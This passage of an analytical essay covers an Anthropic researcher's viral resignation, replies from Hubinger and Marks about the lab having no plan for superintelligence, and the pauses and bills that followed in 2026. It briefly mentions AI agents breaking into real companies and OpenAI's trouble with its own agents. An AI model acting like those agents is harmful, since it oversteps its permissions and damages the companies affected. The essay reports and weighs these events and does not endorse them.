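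But Newport is guessing when he says Hubinger had these agents in mind, since Hubinger wrote about superintelligence. Newport offers no figures for his claim about revenue, and companies may expect to earn a great deal from agents that can work alone for days, even without hacking tools. Hubinger and Marks also didn't say they had no interest in stopping. Marks named commercial pressure and fear of rivals as the reasons companies continue. Those reasons may be inadequate, but Newport doesn't answer the second, that a careless competitor would build the same system.

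In any case, his objection is stronger against Anthropic than against Hubinger. Anthropic can decide what it builds, and if Newport is right, it could give up the most dangerous agents without losing much. Hubinger can't make that decision. If he resigned, the company would keep its agents and lose the person in charge of its alignment research. But he has said publicly that the company has no plan, so he has good reason to oppose, from inside, any project that makes it more dangerous not to have one.

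### What had changed by December

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026). Hubinger and Marks made their statements in reply to him, and as a result the head of alignment research at a leading lab is now on the public record as saying that the lab has no plan for superintelligence.

Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already called for AI regulation, agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Julie Menin, the Speaker of the New York City Council, asked Coxon to testify on 5 October while the council was considering a package of AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

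Stronger claims about his influence are doubtful. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), published four days after he resigned, credited the resignation with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind the same legislation. But the senators had also had all summer to worry about AI agents breaking into real companies, and the leaders of OpenAI had issued their own warnings only days before Coxon did. He may have made it easier for the senators to act, but the timing alone can't show that he caused them to.

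On 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. He cited the faster progress of AI and the Hugging Face attack rather than Coxon's resignation, and he had already signed the employees' letter in July. The resignation may have affected when he published his call, or how many people read it. OpenAI's pause later that month followed trouble with its own agents, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model. Without records of what the companies' leaders discussed, outsiders cannot tell how much Coxon, the letter or the fear of more resignations influenced any of them.

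The race continued, and by the day of Anthropic's share offering, the company had released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. Coxon spent that day outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, where protesters were calling for a ban on AI that can build its own successors. He told AFP that Anthropic should refuse to build such systems and accused it of planning to start as early as the following year.
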